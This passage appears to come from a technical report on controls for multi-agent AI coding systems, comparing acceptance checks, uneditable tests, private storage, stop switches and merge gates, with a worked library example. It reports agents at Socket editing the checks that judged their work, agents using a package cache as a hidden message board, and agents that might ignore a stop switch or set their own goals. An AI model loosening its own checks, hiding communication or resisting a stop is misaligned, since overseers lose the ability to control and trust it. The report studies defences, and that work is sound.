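Bhardwaj and colleagues found serious weaknesses in 47 checks in their own catalogue of agent workflows, although the checks had passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it used a list of known sources to recognize citations, so it never examined any from a source that wasn't on the list.

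After repairing the checks, the researchers tested them on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, and the checks accepted none. When the researchers damaged the work in new ways, the checks accepted 23.3% of the pieces. The first result looked perfect because the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to improve the checks. A team that keeps testing its acceptance criteria on familiar faults could overestimate how well they catch new ones.

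An agent should not control the check on its own work. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' software, the worker can't write to the check, and its own statement that it has finished has no effect. A language model can also review the work, but the work must still pass an ordinary test, so the model can't cause the software to accept work that the test rejects. The model can reject good work, though, which can lead to more rounds of revision. Separating the roles also doesn't guarantee independent judgment, since the same model may have written both the work and the test and misunderstood the request both times.

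At Socket, agents changed the configuration of the checks that judged their work. Jiang and Lysenko plan to test a remedy by randomly assigning pull requests to the usual checks or to additional tests that agents can neither see nor edit. They will count the wrong fixes found within 14 days and set a limit in advance on how much the tests may slow the work. Until they report results, the case for such tests rests on reasoning. Someone also has to keep the tests up to date, because outdated ones will block correct changes.

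### Separate storage and a stop switch

Private storage prevents agents from using each other's notes unnoticed. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, private storage alone prevented every joint success. A developer who separates agents this way also has to separate less obvious places where they can leave notes, such as the package cache that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

Separation has drawbacks. Separated agents can reuse each other's results only through the board, and the computer has to store and process more copies. Lin reports that when hundreds of Cursor's agents worked on their own copies of the code, disk activity became a bottleneck.

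A stop switch is the last resort for every kind of runaway work. In Jiang and Lysenko's setup prompt, agents must check the switch before each write. An agent could keep writing if it forgets to check or decides its work is too important to interrupt. It would be safer for the software that carries out the writes to check the switch, or for the operator to withdraw the agents' credentials.

When a GitHub workflow reaches its stop time, no new runs start, but existing ones continue. Some agents could keep working for up to 20 minutes, the default limit for each agent. An immediate stop is safer if agents are doing damage, but it may leave half of the event times in the old format.

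### Central gates and throughput

A gate for every change can catch problems that no single agent sees, but it can also become a bottleneck. Cursor removed its integrator for that reason. Socket kept human approval, and its automatic merge queue delayed accepted pull requests by a median of 26 minutes. Merges per day doubled over the same period, so the queue didn't prevent the project from speeding up.

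At its peak, Cursor's system made a commit every 3.6 seconds, while Socket merged about 35 pull requests a day. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a pull request can contain several commits, but no person could have reviewed Cursor's changes one by one.

Their errors also had different consequences. Cursor's browser was only an experiment, while at Socket 77% of the agents' merged changes affected code that customers install. Lin reports that Cursor's error rate stayed small and steady without the integrator, but gives no figures. At least 25 wrong fixes passed Socket's gates, and nobody knows how many would have passed without human approval. Neither project compared the same work with and without a gate.

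A project like the library's website can reasonably run automatic checks on every change and require a person's approval only for changes that are hard to undo or that affect the controls themselves. Changes to stored event times and to the tests would need approval, while a new button label would not. This protects less than having a person review every change, because a change that looks minor can still cause serious damage.

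### Which controls have evidence behind them?

| Control | What it mainly limits | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of new tasks | Loops, scope creep and self-assigned goals | Recommended | Waiting and a person's time |
| Creation quota | Growing backlogs | Calculation | Unreported faults |
| Duplicate check and expiry | Repeated reports | Available, effect not measured | Loss of useful tasks |
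| Shared budget | Any loop within one request | 50 trials and mathematical proofs | Unfinished work |
| Depth limit | Long chains of delegation | Proposed, different limits not compared | Blocks some necessary subtasks |
| Trigger rule | Agents that start each other at once | In use on GitHub, effect not measured | Blocks some useful automation |
| Checked writes | Unauthorized edits and repeated states | 200 injected faults of each type | Work to define fields and permissions |
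| Independent acceptance check | Faulty or unfinished work | Tests with deliberately damaged work | Writing and maintaining the check |
| Tests agents can't edit | Agents loosening their own checks | Experiment planned | Maintenance and slower merges |
| Private storage | Contact outside the board | Controlled experiment on small tasks | Less sharing, more copies |
| Merge queue | Changes that fail tests | One project, no comparison | Median delay of 26 minutes |
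| Stop switch | All work | Recommended | Half-finished changes |

The tested controls mostly enforce rules that a program can check exactly, such as a token limit or a permission. There is much less evidence for controls that depend on judging whether a task should exist, and that judgment is the main difficulty with scope creep and self-assigned goals.

### A runaway task on the library's board

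Suppose the library adopts these rules:

1. Each task can lead to one follow-up without approval, as long as the software can trace it to a request. Other new tasks go to "Proposed".
2. The planner can divide a request into at most six tasks. All the tasks under one request, including the planner's, share a limit of 12.
3. Workers can change only the parts of the site that the request covers.
4. Changes to stored event times need the librarian's approval.
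5. Every change must pass tests that agents can't edit.
6. The software holds any change that would return code to an earlier version.
7. Closing a request withdraws write access from every agent working on it.

The librarian files task 41 for the calendar button, and the planner splits it into tasks 42, 43 and 44. Worker A finds the missing time zones and files task 45 as its one follow-up. Worker B prepares a good repair, but the rules delay it by half a day, until the librarian approves the change to the stored times the next morning.

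The repair passes the tests, but no test covers the newsletter, which now prints the wrong hours. A bug-hunting agent reports this as task 46, which goes to "Proposed" because it isn't linked to a request. The librarian has already had complaints about the newsletter, so she releases the task under request 41. The approval step hasn't stopped the loop, because task 46 describes a real fault and she has no reason to refuse it.

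The worker that takes task 46 tries to restore the old time format. A good test of the calendar file would reject this change, but suppose the existing test checks only that the file opens, so the change passes. The software then detects that the change would return the code to the version from before task 45, so it holds the change and shows the librarian both tasks. She rewrites task 46 to require that both the calendar and the newsletter show the correct hour, and asks a programmer to add a test for each. The worker then updates the newsletter to read the new format, which ends the loop before task 47 is created.

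If the worker had restored the old behavior with different code, the comparison would have missed it. A duplicate check based on titles would also have missed task 47, because Worker A would have worded it differently. Tasks 42 to 45 have used four of the 12 places, and each round of the loop uses two more, so the loop could run four times before the limit stopped it. The librarian would still not have a button, but she would have a short list of tasks to investigate instead of one that kept growing.

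Other rules limit scope creep and self-assigned goals. If worker B tries to rewrite the booking pages as part of its repair, the software rejects the edit because the request doesn't cover them. An agent that files a task for reminder emails without linking it to a request needs the librarian's approval. But worker A needs no approval if it files the same task as its one follow-up and explains that the emails will help visitors find the button. The library would then have to deny the agents permission to send email or accept that these rules can't catch every self-assigned goal.

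The librarian's workload depends on how many proposals she releases. With the follow-up rate from the quota table and four requests a day, releasing a quarter of the proposals gives a reproduction number of about 0.78. The agents then do about 18 tasks a day, and she reads about eight proposals, which takes 16 minutes at two minutes each. If the agents can finish 30 tasks a day, she can release up to about 46% of the proposals before the backlog grows.
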